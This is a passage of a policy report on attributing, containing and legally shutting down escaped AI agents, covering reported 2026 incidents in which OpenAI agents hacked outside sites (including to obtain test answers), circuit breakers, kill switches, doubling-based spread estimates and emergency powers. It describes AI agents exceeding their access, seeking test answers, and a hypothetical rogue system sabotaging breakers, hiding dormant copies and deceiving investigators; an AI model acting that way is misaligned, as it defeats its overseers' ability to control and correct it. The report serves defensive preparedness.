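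The developer's logs are the best evidence, but developers may be slow to share them. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters had published the story. In the Medicare case, outsiders disagreed about whether there had been a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found from archived code that the site itself directed visitors to a page that needed no login. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the agent's logs at that point. OpenAI later said in an email quoted by Information Age that the model had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions, which makes an innocent explanation less likely. But this is still OpenAI's summary, not the logs themselves, and a government accused of an attack would presumably be believed less readily.

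### False claims of lost control

A state could attack a rival with an AI agent and then say that the agent had escaped. It could run the agent on its own computers, keep its orders off the record and hand over logs that show no orders. A more cautious government might wait for an agent to escape by accident, then delay stopping it while it harmed a rival. The claim that the agent escaped would then be true, so investigators would need to find out when the government knew. The government could easily pass off a deliberate pause as a delay like OpenAI's 29 days in the Medicare case.

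Logs should reassure the victim less when a guilty state could easily forge them. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a rival attacked it, and the rival produces logs that indicate an accident. A real accident would yield such logs 90% of the time. If a guilty state could forge them convincingly only 30% of the time, the probability of guilt falls to 57%, and by the earlier threshold the government should cooperate. If a guilty state could do so 80% of the time, the probability falls only to 78%, and the government should confront its rival. Easy forgery therefore also hurts honest states, which lose a way to prove their innocence.

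Actions are harder to fake than documents. A government that has lost control of an AI agent will usually want it stopped, and can show this by shutting down its own affected machines, letting foreign engineers question its staff and helping to disconnect copies abroad. A government that was lying would have to end its own attack to keep up the pretence, which would help the victim unless the attack had already achieved its purpose.

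The agent's targets are another clue. OpenAI (2026) explains that agents used advanced hacking at Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. Bollinger and colleagues list this kind of mismatch between skill and target as a warning sign. A state would rarely use such skills to get test answers, though it might add a few pointless targets as cover.

Governments may also have reasons to hide a real accident. In RAND's European exercises, the state had publicly backed and funded the company whose model was causing the trouble, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure. A third party might also plant evidence to frame another. FDD (2025), an American think tank that campaigns for a tougher policy towards Russia, has raised the possibility that Russia did this with false signs of a Ukrainian chemical weapons stockpile.

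### Whether rivals would trust an international team

The closest precedent for an international attribution team is at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on those weapons. A fact-finding mission investigates whether an attack happened, and a separate Investigation and Identification Team investigates who was responsible for attacks in Syria. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*, member states created the identification team in 2018, after Russia vetoed a joint UN-OPCW mission.

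The team's fifth report, by the OPCW (2026), concerns a chlorine attack that injured at least 35 people in the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, with help from nine outside experts. They considered whether opponents of the government had staged the attack, and whether "rogue" units had acted without orders, which is close to the question an AI team would face. They found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinder. The team only establishes facts, and the OPCW's member states decide whether a country has broken the treaty.

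The report appeared more than nine years after the attack. The team did not start on this case until 2024, and it cannot compel anyone to provide evidence. Syria's government kept the team out of the country until it fell from power in December 2024. The new government gave the team access and documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of its investigations.

The team's careful work has not persuaded Russia, an ally of the old Syrian government. In *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing*, Nebenzia called the team illegitimate and argued that nobody could guarantee how evidence collected after years of war had been handled. Russia's envoy to the OPCW told TASS that naming culprits encroached on the Security Council's rights. The European Union treated the fifth report as grounds for condemnation in EEAS's *Syria* (2026). A technical finding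 can give undecided governments a reason to act, but it will probably not convince a government that considers the investigators illegitimate.

A team investigating AI incidents would have some advantages. Cooperation can make attribution fast, since OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened within days once they shared information. The United States and China would both have a practical reason to find the truth if an agent were spreading through their networks, whereas Russia had little to gain from a finding against Syria.

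Evidence about an AI system would be easier to destroy or alter than evidence of a chemical attack. The OPCW has held the remains of the Kafr Zeita cylinder since April 2017, but a developer can delete or rewrite its logs in seconds. Developers could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with an international body, which would expose later changes. But a state that planned a deception from the start could still record false logs.

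The team would also need to set the terms of its own access. METR (2026) took no payment for its assessment of the Hugging Face breach, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. But OpenAI chose the dates the assessment covered, and it excluded earlier incidents and the company's own investigation. Such limits may be tolerable when a company has admitted responsibility, but they would ruin a finding meant to prevent a war.

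Governments would therefore have to agree before an incident on the team's members and its right to see logs. Chinese and American specialists should examine the same raw data together, so that neither government has to rely on the other's summary. A more modest option would be for an AI agency to lend experts to a national investigation, which would be quicker to arrange but less convincing to the accused. The OPCW has promised similar help, according to a UK government statement that welcomed its offer of technical expertise to Ukrainian-led efforts to identify those behind chemical attacks.

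Even a well-designed investigative team would find it much easier to show which system acted than to show that nobody ordered it to. The team should report each conclusion separately, with its own level of confidence, and start with a list of the machines running the agent. Both governments need that list whether they plan to work together or defend themselves separately, and either can use it without accepting blame.

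## Technical containment and its limits

A list of the machines running an escaped agent is useful only if somebody can disconnect them. Politicians often imagine a kill switch for this purpose. President Trump has said that we "always have something to stop them", according to Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, describe a kill switch as a way for an organisation to rapidly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants already use them. But a refinery's staff know where their pumps are, while an escaped agent may be running on computers its developer has never heard of. Lawmakers who want AI kill switches have yet to settle what the switch would turn off, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License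 to Kill AI?*

### What an AI system depends on

Gruetzemacher would target the infrastructure a system needs to keep running and spreading. He lists five kinds, roughly in order of how much shutting each one down would harm everyone else.

| Infrastructure | What it gives the AI system | Who else relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Computing power to run copies | Companies and public services that rent the same machines |
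| Networks | A way to spread, and to coordinate copies | Banks, phone companies, emergency services |
| Robots | A way to act physically without human help | Warehouses, factories, farms |
| Production | New chips, machines and spare parts | Anyone who buys food, medicine or other goods |
| Power | Electricity for everything above | Hospitals, waterworks, households |

Gruetzemacher argues that a system needs all five to operate worldwide, though fewer might sustain it in one region. An agent that escaped today would presumably depend mostly on data centres, networks and power, because people still build and repair the computers.

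Responders do not have to destroy the system at this stage. A copy can stay on a disconnected computer as long as it cannot act or spread.

Even a known data centre can be hard to turn off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) suggests that cutting the electricity would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. It calls cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop", partly because data centres have backup supplies. In two recent events, these supplies kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A shutdown therefore requires turning off the backup supply too.

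A data center may house many customers. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, notes that one customer's misbehaving AI is hard to distinguish from everyone else's activity, which can force the operator to either shut down the whole site or do nothing. He recommends investing in ways to map what is running and stop only the offending part.

### Circuit breakers and escalating measures

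Gruetzemacher models his circuit breakers for AI accidents on safeguards already used elsewhere. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect when their frequency drifts, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. An AI circuit breaker could be as simple as a limit on how fast an agent may act. In Jackson's example, a purchasing agent mistakenly orders thousands of parts instead of one, and a cap on orders per hour would keep the mistake small.

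Circuit breakers can also work on a larger scale. A regulator could have the means to stop a type of AI system across an industry, and several countries could agree in advance to separate their networks. Gruetzemacher thinks engineers could install many of them now with little political difficulty, because other industries already have them.

He also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that damage to the breaker disconnects the system. This stops an AI system from keeping itself online by sabotaging the breaker. But anyone who damages the breaker can cause an outage, so the rule suits a trading system better than one that runs a hospital.

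Officials facing an adversarial system would first isolate particular machines, then disrupt networks, and finally shut down infrastructure. Each step needs approval from a higher level of government than the last. This escalation plan is much harder to prepare than a circuit breaker, because governments have to agree on who may approve measures that would hurt their own citizens.

Responders who cannot tell an accident from an adversary could start by triggering a circuit breaker and watching whether the activity stops. A runaway interaction between trading agents should stop when the breaker cuts their connections. If the activity moves elsewhere or resumes after the reset, responders should suspect an adversary and escalate. Resetting is risky if they guess wrong, which is a good reason to restart systems in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them, as Gruetzemacher advises.

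### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes according to how drastic a response they justify.

| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Measures against an adversarial system | Circuit breakers for an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little beyond a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, use of other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, closed test environments, steps that need human approval |
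| 1 | Significant restrictions | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency limits on computing |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting the links between their infrastructure |

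His example of Class 0 is an agent in a data centre that spreads malicious software through previously unknown flaws until its operators notice and end the run. The software may do a lot of damage, but the response at worst interrupts service for other customers in the building for a while. The Hugging Face breach needed nothing beyond Class 0.

Class 1 might involve a swarm of agents in data centres in several countries. Cloud companies would shut down whole regions of their service, and network operators would cut connections between them. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage gives some idea of the cost. A faulty update from the security company crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Jackson cites estimates of about $13 billion in losses worldwide, including more than $5 billion for American firms. A deliberate shutdown lasting several days could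 easily cost more. Gruetzemacher expects a disruption of that length to cause severe shortages by breaking supply chains. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) advises organisations to plan for such a shutdown.

Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to fall between these two classes. A system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread widely, so he thinks responders are unlikely to need to restrict just two or three. Planners should therefore not count on practising with medium-sized emergencies before a large one.

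Class 2 is for a capable system that already runs factories and power stations and resists every attempt to stop it. Officials would cut power across whole regions. Gruetzemacher expects this to harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water, and reserves it for cases where humans are about to lose control permanently. He requires extremely high confidence in the evidence, but concedes that this may take time to establish.

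He is not entirely consistent about circuit breakers in Class 2. The framework lists some, yet he says they are generally unsuitable because a false alarm would be catastrophic. He makes an exception for breakers with extreme thresholds, in case people can no longer carry out a shutdown themselves.

His rule for moving up a class also needs adjusting. He suggests that a class of measures becomes justified when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measures would do. This rightly discourages blacking out a country over a broken website. But a spreading system may have done little damage when it is easiest to contain, so officials should compare the damage the measures would do with the future damage they would prevent.

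### Why hours matter

Suppose that one escaped agent copies itself every 12 hours, and that every copy does the same. If nothing limits it, the number of copies after *t* hours is

*N* = 2^(*t*/12)

At one doubling every 12 hours, a single copy would become 262,144 copies (2^18) in nine days. This illustrates how doubling works and is not a forecast. Neither the Hugging Face breach nor the Medicare breach is known to have involved copying of this kind.

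Several things would slow the growth. A capable model needs specialised chips, often several at once, and most are already in use. Renting them takes money or stolen accounts, and cloud companies may notice the bills. Moving a large model between computers takes time and leaves traces. Defenders will also fix the flaws that let it in. Household devices are plentiful but weak, and Gruetzemacher expects a system scattered across them to run very slowly.

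A simple way to include such limits is to assume that there is room for only *K* copies. The standard formula for growth towards a ceiling, with *n* for the number of doubling periods, is

*N* = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) / 2^*n*)

| Time since escape | Doubling periods | Copies with no limit | Copies with room for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 days | 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 5 days | 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
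| 7 days | 14 | 16,384 | 943 |
| 9 days | 18 | 262,144 | 996 |

The limit on hardware greatly reduces the number of copies by day nine but hardly changes it in the first three days. Responders who act on day three face about 60 copies with or without the limit, and those who wait until day five face at least 500. The limit therefore makes the worst case much less severe but gives responders no extra time at the start.

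The same arithmetic shows why responders should stop the copying before they start deleting. If they delete a fraction *f* of the copies every 12 hours while the rest keep doubling, the total is multiplied by 2 × (1 − *f*) each time, so it falls only if *f* is more than half. If a team deletes 40% of the copies every 12 hours, the total still grows by 20% each time. If network operators first cut the connections that the copies spread through, the same team will eventually delete them all.

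Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They consider ordinary security tools such as firewalls essential, but say these may not be enough. The developer has the best chance to act early. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without much stronger regulation, nobody else is likely to stop a truly adversarial system while Class 0 measures are still enough.

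### Three last resorts

If early containment fails, governments might consider measures that affect the whole world at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer 2025, RAND PE-A4361-1) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It assumes a rogue system that has spread worldwide, or soon will, and that threatens a catastrophe. It finds none of the three reliable.

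The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, created by exploding a nuclear warhead far above the ground. The pulse creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics without directly harming people. Vermeer estimates that a single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

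Nobody knows how much equipment a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would destroy. Ordinary walls weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold, so the computers in a large data centre might survive. Power lines are more vulnerable, but people would need electricity to fight whatever was left of the AI system. If the system had shielded robots or stored backups, the attack could leave it better off than its opponents. The attack would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

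Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but the network has few central points of failure. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The companies that carry most long-distance traffic could stop announcing routes through their networks. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The operators of the root servers could switch them off. These servers sit at the top of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. This is more feasible, because nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would work for about a day. The system exists for human convenience, and a capable AI might manage without it.
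- Engineers could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 of these exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

Each of these measures might slow a rogue system's spread but would not remove it. People would have to coordinate the search for surviving copies without the internet.

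The remaining option is to use other AI against the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that finds the system and deletes it. If the hunter's makers keep it under tight control, it may lose to an opponent with no such restrictions, but if they give it enough freedom to win, they may lose control of it as well. The hunter would have one real advantage, since its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue system would have to use whatever computers it could find.

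Vermeer considers such tools more promising than the other two options but highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them only to clean up after containment, because they cannot immediately cut a system off from what it needs.

Vermeer's conclusions are bleak partly because he left out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, and anything that would require long negotiations with other governments. His paper is good evidence that no country should expect to rescue the world alone at the last minute. It provides much less evidence about what several countries could do with a plan they had already agreed and practised, and he recommends making such plans.

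### Neutralization and recovery

Containment measures continue to cause damage even after they have stopped the AI system from doing so. Businesses will want their networks back, and politicians will be under pressure to restore them before engineers have found every copy of the system.

Suppose that responders contain the 262,144 copies from the earlier illustration and delete 99.9% of them, leaving about 262. If the responders then reconnect everything and the survivors resume doubling every 12 hours, there will be as many copies as before in about five days. Even a single surviving copy would need only nine days to reach that number. As Gruetzemacher points out, the survivors might also have learned from the failed attempt, so a second attempt at containment could be harder.

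In an accidental case, neutralization may be as simple as switching off the feature that let the agents trigger one another. An adversarial system may try to survive, for example by leaving dormant copies on forgotten devices or by deceiving or persuading the people investigating it. Investigators should therefore work on isolated machines and avoid relying on the system's statements.

The surest method is to keep the containment in place permanently or to replace the affected computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. A more practical plan would restore services in stages. Hospitals and waterworks could return first, on networks separate from the large computing sites, which would come back last. Before starting each new stage, engineers would wait long enough for any surviving copy to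 double several times. If copies doubled every 12 hours, one would become 16 after two days, which is easier to notice than one and still few enough to isolate.

Each extra day that officials wait to restore networks or power adds to the harm. They can reduce this harm by reconnecting the services that people need most and that offer an AI system the least computing power.

Recovery then has to repair the damage from both the incident and the containment. Jackson expects this work to differ from storm recovery because, if an AI system has disrupted an electric utility, staff may spend less time mending lines than clearing false information from the computers that manage the grid. Gruetzemacher would consider even a fast recovery inadequate if it restored every service but left power concentrated in a few hands or closed off future choices.

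### False alarms and cheaper shutdowns

How much officials can automate depends on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a circuit breaker trips by mistake once every ten years. If it isolates one data centre at a cost of $1 million, false alarms cost an average of $100,000 a year, which is little to pay for the protection. If it triggers a Class 1 shutdown that costs as much as the CrowdStrike outage, false alarms cost an average of $1.3 billion a year.

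For Class 2, the rarity of real emergencies makes the problem worse. Suppose an alarm detects every real emergency and gives a false warning only once in 20 years. If a real emergency happens once in 1,000 years, the alarm will give 50 false warnings for each true one. Even an alarm this good could justify only a closer look. Officials would need separate evidence, such as reports from engineers at several sites that they could no longer switch off their own machines.

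Gruetzemacher proposes making the shutdown itself less harmful. Under the earlier rule, *p* × *H* > *C*, the chance of a real emergency times the harm prevented has to exceed the cost of responding. Suppose *H* is $1 trillion. If a shutdown costs $500 billion, officials should order it only when they are more than 50% sure the emergency is real. If stockpiles of food and medicine, along with better backup power, reduce the cost to $100 billion, the threshold falls to 10%. Evidence usually builds up over time, so a lower threshold lets officials act sooner, while there are fewer copies to find.

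Jackson also proposes changes that would keep containment possible against a very capable system. Robots would stop working unless they regularly received permission from equipment under human control, and hardware would enforce this so that software could not override it. Power stations would have shutdown controls that nobody could disable over a network, and restarting a station would require two people on site. He adds that vital services should keep a way to run without AI, even if it is slower and more expensive.

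Gruetzemacher describes this kind of hardening as more politically feasible than slowing AI development or making AI safe. That may be true of individual measures. But governments often neglect to prepare for disasters that have not happened yet, and he acknowledges that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. He also acknowledges that it is unclear which organisation could manage the larger engineering effort.

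Making shutdowns less damaging could also tempt officials to order them too readily, so checks are still needed on who may give the order. Some kinds of hardening also help a rogue system. A generator that keeps a hospital open during a blackout saves lives, but one at a data centre may keep the rogue system running. Data centres can still have generators, but staff need a way to turn them off by hand.

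### Standing capabilities

The players in Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency exercises wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug. They had none, so they used the US government's general list of critical sectors, which does not identify specific facilities to contact. Jackson warns that responders could find it impossible to work out what to shut down in the time available unless they have prepared with local AI companies.

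An agency could prepare much of this in advance without controlling any machines itself.

| Capability | What an international agency could hold | What must stay with operators |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | A small team, on call at all hours, that can examine a captured model and its logs | Engineers who know their own systems |
| Contacts at cloud providers | A regularly tested list of duty officers at every large provider | Staff on duty who can isolate a customer's machines |
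| Register of large computing sites | Each site's location, operator, network links, power supply and backup generators | Live records of which customers are using which machines |
| Tested shutdown procedures | Common standards, joint drills and records of the results | The switches, and the people trained to use them |
| Backup communications | Phone or radio links that do not depend on the public internet, and printed contact lists | Compatible equipment at each site |

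Shutdown switches should stay with data centre operators for two reasons. If an agency could turn off the world's data centres remotely, anyone who broke into its computers could do the same, including the AI system it was trying to stop. Operators also know what else is on their machines, such as a hospital's patient records, while an official abroad might not.

The weakness of this arrangement is that an operator may hesitate, especially if a shutdown would drive away customers. Drills can reveal this before an emergency. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers hold regular exercises, and an agency could extend them to cloud companies. The agency could phone a provider without warning, ask it to isolate one test account, and measure how long this takes. A good drill would also check that staff can turn off the backup generators and that the emergency phones work during an internet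 outage.

A register of computing sites would need strong protection, because it would also be a target list for terrorists and hostile states. National governments could keep the most sensitive details, such as floor plans and power connections, and give the agency only what it needs to reach the right operator. Somani and colleagues want governments to track computing resources anyway, which would help keep the register up to date.

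Even a complete register would miss agents on household devices or small private servers. Responders would need help from internet providers and device makers to contain those. Robots would be even harder to contain. Some of Smith and colleagues' players wanted physical off switches built into them, but others worried about security and civil rights. Many robots are also imported, so the company that knows how to stop one may be in another country.

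## Emergency powers to order a shutdown

A data centre operator who doubts an alarm may be unwilling to cut off a paying customer, so somebody needs the legal authority to insist. An emergency power is authority to order measures in a crisis that the law would not allow in normal times. Anyone drafting one has to settle seven points:

- Trigger: what has to happen before anyone can use the power.
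- Decision-maker: who decides to use it.
- Standard of evidence: how sure the decision-maker must be.
- Permitted orders: what the decision-maker can require, and of whom.
- Duration: how long an order lasts.
- Review: who can overturn it.
- Compensation: who pays for the damage, especially after a false alarm.

### Powers of existing international bodies

Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern. A committee of experts advises first, but the director-general alone decides, so no government has a veto. In July 2022 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the committee's 15 members opposed it.

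A WHO emergency declaration leads only to recommendations, which governments may ignore. When Tedros declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, WHO advised against restricting travel, but many governments restricted it anyway. WHO's emergency committee had split over COVID-19 a week earlier, and Tedros had waited. If copies of an AI agent doubled every 12 hours, a week's delay would let them multiply about 16,000-fold.

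The UN Security Council can give orders that bind every member state. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter defines none of these terms. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak a threat to international peace and security, so it could presumably say the same of an escaped AI system. Article 41 then lets it order the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which would cover cutting the links between countries' networks.

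The UN Security Council can move quickly when its permanent members agree. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it began, 2 August 1990, and imposed a trade embargo four days later. But any permanent member can veto a shutdown order, just as it can veto sanctions. A veto can also keep a mistaken order in force, because the Council has to vote to lift an order that has no end date.

Only national regulators, not the IAEA, can order a reactor shut down, and the war in Ukraine has shown that even a regulator's order may not be enough. In June 2023 Ukraine's regulator ordered all six reactors at the Zaporizhzhia power plant into cold shutdown. Russia controlled the plant, whose managers kept at least one reactor hot to produce steam until April 2024. The IAEA had experts on site throughout but could only urge the managers to find another source of steam. A shutdown order for a data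 centre could also be ignored if the centre were in disputed territory or in any country whose government rejected the order.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States has already used a national power to take advanced AI models offline. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a directive received at 5.21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees.

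Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) is time-stamped 10.36 pm, so the shutdown took about five hours at most. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

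Fortune (2026) reported that the government feared users could get around the models' safeguards. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

A national order can therefore cut off a model worldwide within hours if one company controls access to it. Customers in other countries lost access, although their governments had no formal part in the decision. But the order addressed misuse by customers, so it left Anthropic's American staff free to run both models, and it would not have stopped anyone running a copy on stolen servers.

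The order was much weaker on evidence and review. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. It also reports speculation that the government singled Anthropic out, since the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February.

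Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the reported technique exposed only capabilities that weaker models also had. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders could not weigh the government's case because they had not seen it. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. No such process existed. An executive order that President Trump had signed ten days earlier set up only voluntary checks before release.

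### The European Union's power to recall models

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that a company restrict the market availability of a general-purpose model, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses.

The standard of evidence is oddly vaguer for a recall than for measures to reduce a risk, even though a recall is more drastic. Before requesting risk-reduction measures, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. For a recall, Article 93 requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate".

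The procedure would probably be too slow for an escape. Officials describe compliance dialogues with companies as their "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that if a company offers commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The AI Act's preamble, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, also gives model companies the procedural rights in a 2019 regulation on product safety, which normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. An emergency would need the exception for urgent cases, which lets the authority act first and hear the company afterwards.

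Staffing is another constraint. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation to increase supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. It is not known to have done so by early December.

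The EU may not even have the authority in the cases that matter most. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Even if it does, Article 93 mainly gives power over products on the European market. A recall can stop a company from offering a model to Europeans, but it does not disconnect a copy already running on somebody else's servers.

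### China's emergency plan

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how China has included AI in its disaster planning. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as subjects for "mass monitoring and prevention". In September 2025, a national standards committee updated guidelines that define four levels of severity and advise AI companies on each stage of a response, from prevention to recovery.

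Listing AI incidents does not by itself give any official the power to switch off a model. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues find that Chinese regulation concentrates on checks before release. China's Cybersecurity Law comes closer to providing a shutdown power. It lets authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area to deal with a major public security incident, with approval from the State Council, the national cabinet. This might cover a city where escaped copies of a model were running, if officials classed the escape as such an incident.

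The Chinese government could probably make a domestic company switch off a model quickly, whatever the plan contains. The lack of a published procedure matters more to other countries, because they would not know which office could give the order or what evidence it would require.

### The powers compared

| Part | WHO director-general | Security Council | European Commission | US order of June 2026 |
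|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A health risk that may spread between countries and need a joint response | A threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression | A breach of the AI Act or a serious systemic risk | Not published |
| Decision-maker | One official, after expert advice | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | The Commission | The Commerce Department |
| Standard of evidence | Scientific evidence, but no set level of certainty | None | "Necessary and appropriate" for a recall | Not published |
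| Permitted orders | Recommendations to states | Binding orders to states | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Suspension of access for foreign nationals |
| Duration | Three months, renewable | Until the Council ends it, unless it sets a date | No fixed limit | 18 days, with no limit announced |
| Review | Experts advise again before renewal | No regular appeal | EU courts | No procedure announced |
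| Compensation | None | States can consult the Council about economic losses | No special scheme | None announced |

Of these four powers, only the American order has switched off advanced AI models, and it is also the one whose trigger and evidence the public knows least about. The shutdown was fast because Anthropic controlled access to both models and could comply in hours, not because of the secrecy. The government could have published its reasons two days later without delaying the shutdown.

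### Three designs for an international body

An international AI body could give advice, as the WHO does. It could instead issue orders that a treaty has defined in advance and that member states would carry out under their own laws. The most ambitious design would give it direct technical control, for example by letting it withhold an electronic permission that AI chips need to keep running.

Treaty orders would work only if governments prepared for them domestically. Two years before the Anthropic order, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommended in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the US government have written plans for particular AI emergencies, with triggers that activate them, regular drills and clear responsibilities for each agency. A treaty could require every member to make the same preparations and to pass a law that lets a named official order a data centre to disconnect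 a machine.

Suppose again that the number of copies of an escaped agent doubles every 12 hours. At hour 24, when four copies are running in data centres in countries A, B and C, the agent's developer phones the international body. Country C, which has a veto in the Security Council, suspects that the warning is a trick to make it switch off a valuable site. Its engineers need until hour 108 to satisfy themselves that the danger is real.

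- Advice only: experts meet, and the director recommends disconnection at hour 42. A and B disconnect their sites at hour 48.
- Treaty orders: duty officers check the report against a list of triggers and issue an order at hour 30. States have six hours to carry it out.
- Direct switches: enough key-holders agree by hour 25, and the switches cut off all three sites at hour 26.

In the false-alarm case, nothing has escaped, the developer discovers its mistake at hour 40, and each disconnected site loses $1 million an hour. If all three countries cooperate, the designs compare as follows. The row on refusal assumes that the copies are spread evenly between the countries.

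| Test | Advice only | Treaty orders | Direct switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: copies when cooperating countries disconnect | 16 | 8 | 4 or 5 |
| Veto: copies in C at hour 108 if C refuses until then | About 170 | About 170 | None, if C has not bypassed the switch |
| Error: cost of the false alarm | None | $12 million | $42 million |
| Abuse: what a government can do about a politically motivated shutdown | Ignore the advice | Refuse, and break the treaty | Very little until the switch is released |

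In this example, treaty orders halve the number of copies because nobody has to debate what to recommend. The example allows six hours to carry out the orders, which is longer than the American order took. However, copies on many companies' servers would take longer to reach than two models at one company.

In country C, a treaty order has the same effect as advice, because the copies there keep doubling until C acts. Going to the Security Council would not help, since C could veto any order against itself. Treaty members could agree in advance that if a country refuses a shutdown order, the others will cut their network links to the affected sites there. This would not stop the copies in C, but it would make it harder for them to spread back to A and B.

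Direct switches are the only design that could override C, so C would probably never install them. Even if it did, it could still send engineers to bypass them, as Russia's control of the Zaporizhzhia plant suggests. A false alarm would also do more harm, because the switches act before anyone has had time to find the mistake. Using a fast switch therefore requires better evidence than using a slow procedure, but less evidence is usually available in the first hours of an incident.

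Treaty orders therefore look like the best of the three, if they are narrow. An international body could order states to disconnect machines that investigators had already identified, but only advise them on wider measures such as closing networks. A mistaken order would then take a few sites offline for a few hours. But if a system had spread beyond the known machines, the body could not order a regional shutdown, so governments would have to decide whether to impose one, and some would decide too late.

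### Abuse and attack

Critics have good reason to worry about political abuse. Governments already use emergencies to justify shutting down communications. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, China cut most of the region off from the internet for about ten months. India's government cut off internet access in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019, when it ended the region's autonomy.

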